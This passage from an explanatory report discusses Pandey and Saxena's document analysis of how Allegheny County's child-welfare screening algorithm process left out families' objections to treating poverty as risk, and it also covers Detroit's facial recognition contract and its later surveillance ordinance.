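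Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that the county never treated this objection in its official documents as something that might affect the design. They examined eight documents from 2014 to 2024, including the call for bids, an ethical review, evaluations and two versions of an FAQ. For each, they recorded who speaks, what the county calls people's contributions, how it justifies its decisions and what is missing.

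The updated list of questions says community engagement "has been a priority for the County throughout the project" and mentions six meetings on the tool. The county held three early on to hear from "key external stakeholders". A separate evaluation lists the people consulted: county staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document in which affected families appear as participants.

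That evaluation also describes community meetings where some people asked whether the tool would collect new data about families. The presenters answered that it used only data the county already had. This answers a question about privacy, but it does not address the concern of a mother who thinks the county already has too much data about her because she is poor.

The ethical review approved the tool largely because it was accurate. The reviewers found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate instrument available. But people who object to treating poverty as risk are making such an argument, since a prediction can be accurate because a system has monitored some families more closely than others.

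Pandey and Saxena call this pattern the "legibility trap". An agency decides in advance what it will record, such as attendance figures or comments on data security, so an objection to the whole idea goes unrecorded. This is a failure at the first of the six steps in the housing-benefit example, where somebody should record the finding.

### How strong the Allegheny evidence is

Pandey and Saxena read documents and did not interview anyone, so they can show that particular documents leave out the objection, but not that nobody raised it or that officials never discussed it. Families may have attended the three other meetings that the county counted, and advocacy groups may have spoken for them.

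Pandey and Saxena's method also has a gap. They planned to compare a community-written document with the official ones in each of their three cases, but they list one only for Detroit and Oakland, not for Allegheny. Their evidence that families objected to the use of poverty comes from earlier research by Brown and colleagues, published in 2019, three years after the tool went into use.

That research strengthens their case in a way they do not mention. One of its authors, Rhema Vaithianathan, was also the lead author of the county's report on how the tool was developed, so at least one of the people who built the tool had helped to document what families thought of such systems. By 2019, it would be difficult to argue that the later official documents left out the objection because nobody involved knew of it.

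The county describes the project much more favourably, as a model of responsible practice with competitive bidding, an outside ethical review and published evaluations. In late 2018 it replaced the tool with a second version that it expected to predict better. But better prediction does not address the families' objection to the role of poverty. Even if the county reduced that role in any version, families would not know whether their objection had anything to do with the change unless the county published its reason.

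County staff have also corrected some of the tool's effects. Pandey and Saxena cite a study by Cheng and colleagues, who found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in how often the county investigated a report. Hotline workers reduced the gap to 9% by looking at each case as a whole. This benefited families, but it came from employees' judgement rather than from anything families had said.

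Allegheny published far more about its algorithm than most agencies do, and its critics needed that material to write their analysis. But it had no duty to answer objections raised outside its own meetings, including the objection that it should not use such a tool. It had invited bids for the technology in 2014, so families who came to a later meeting would have found the decision about whether to use it already partly made. Later evaluations checked the tool's accuracy and its effects on different racial groups. The county could also have consulted families a second time to ask whether it had understood their complaint.

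Putting an objection on the record does not guarantee that it will change the decision. Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without a public hearing. When the city council voted on the technology in September 2020, the activist Tawana Petty told members that Detroit was using it against Black residents while mainly white cities were banning it. A councilmember replied that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract.

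Years of campaigning led to a 2021 law that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city adopts new surveillance technology. But the law lets the police go ahead without the council's approval in "exigent circumstances", and according to Pandey and Saxena, the police decide what those are. Petty, who said she was "beyond exhausted", expected them to use the exception repeatedly.
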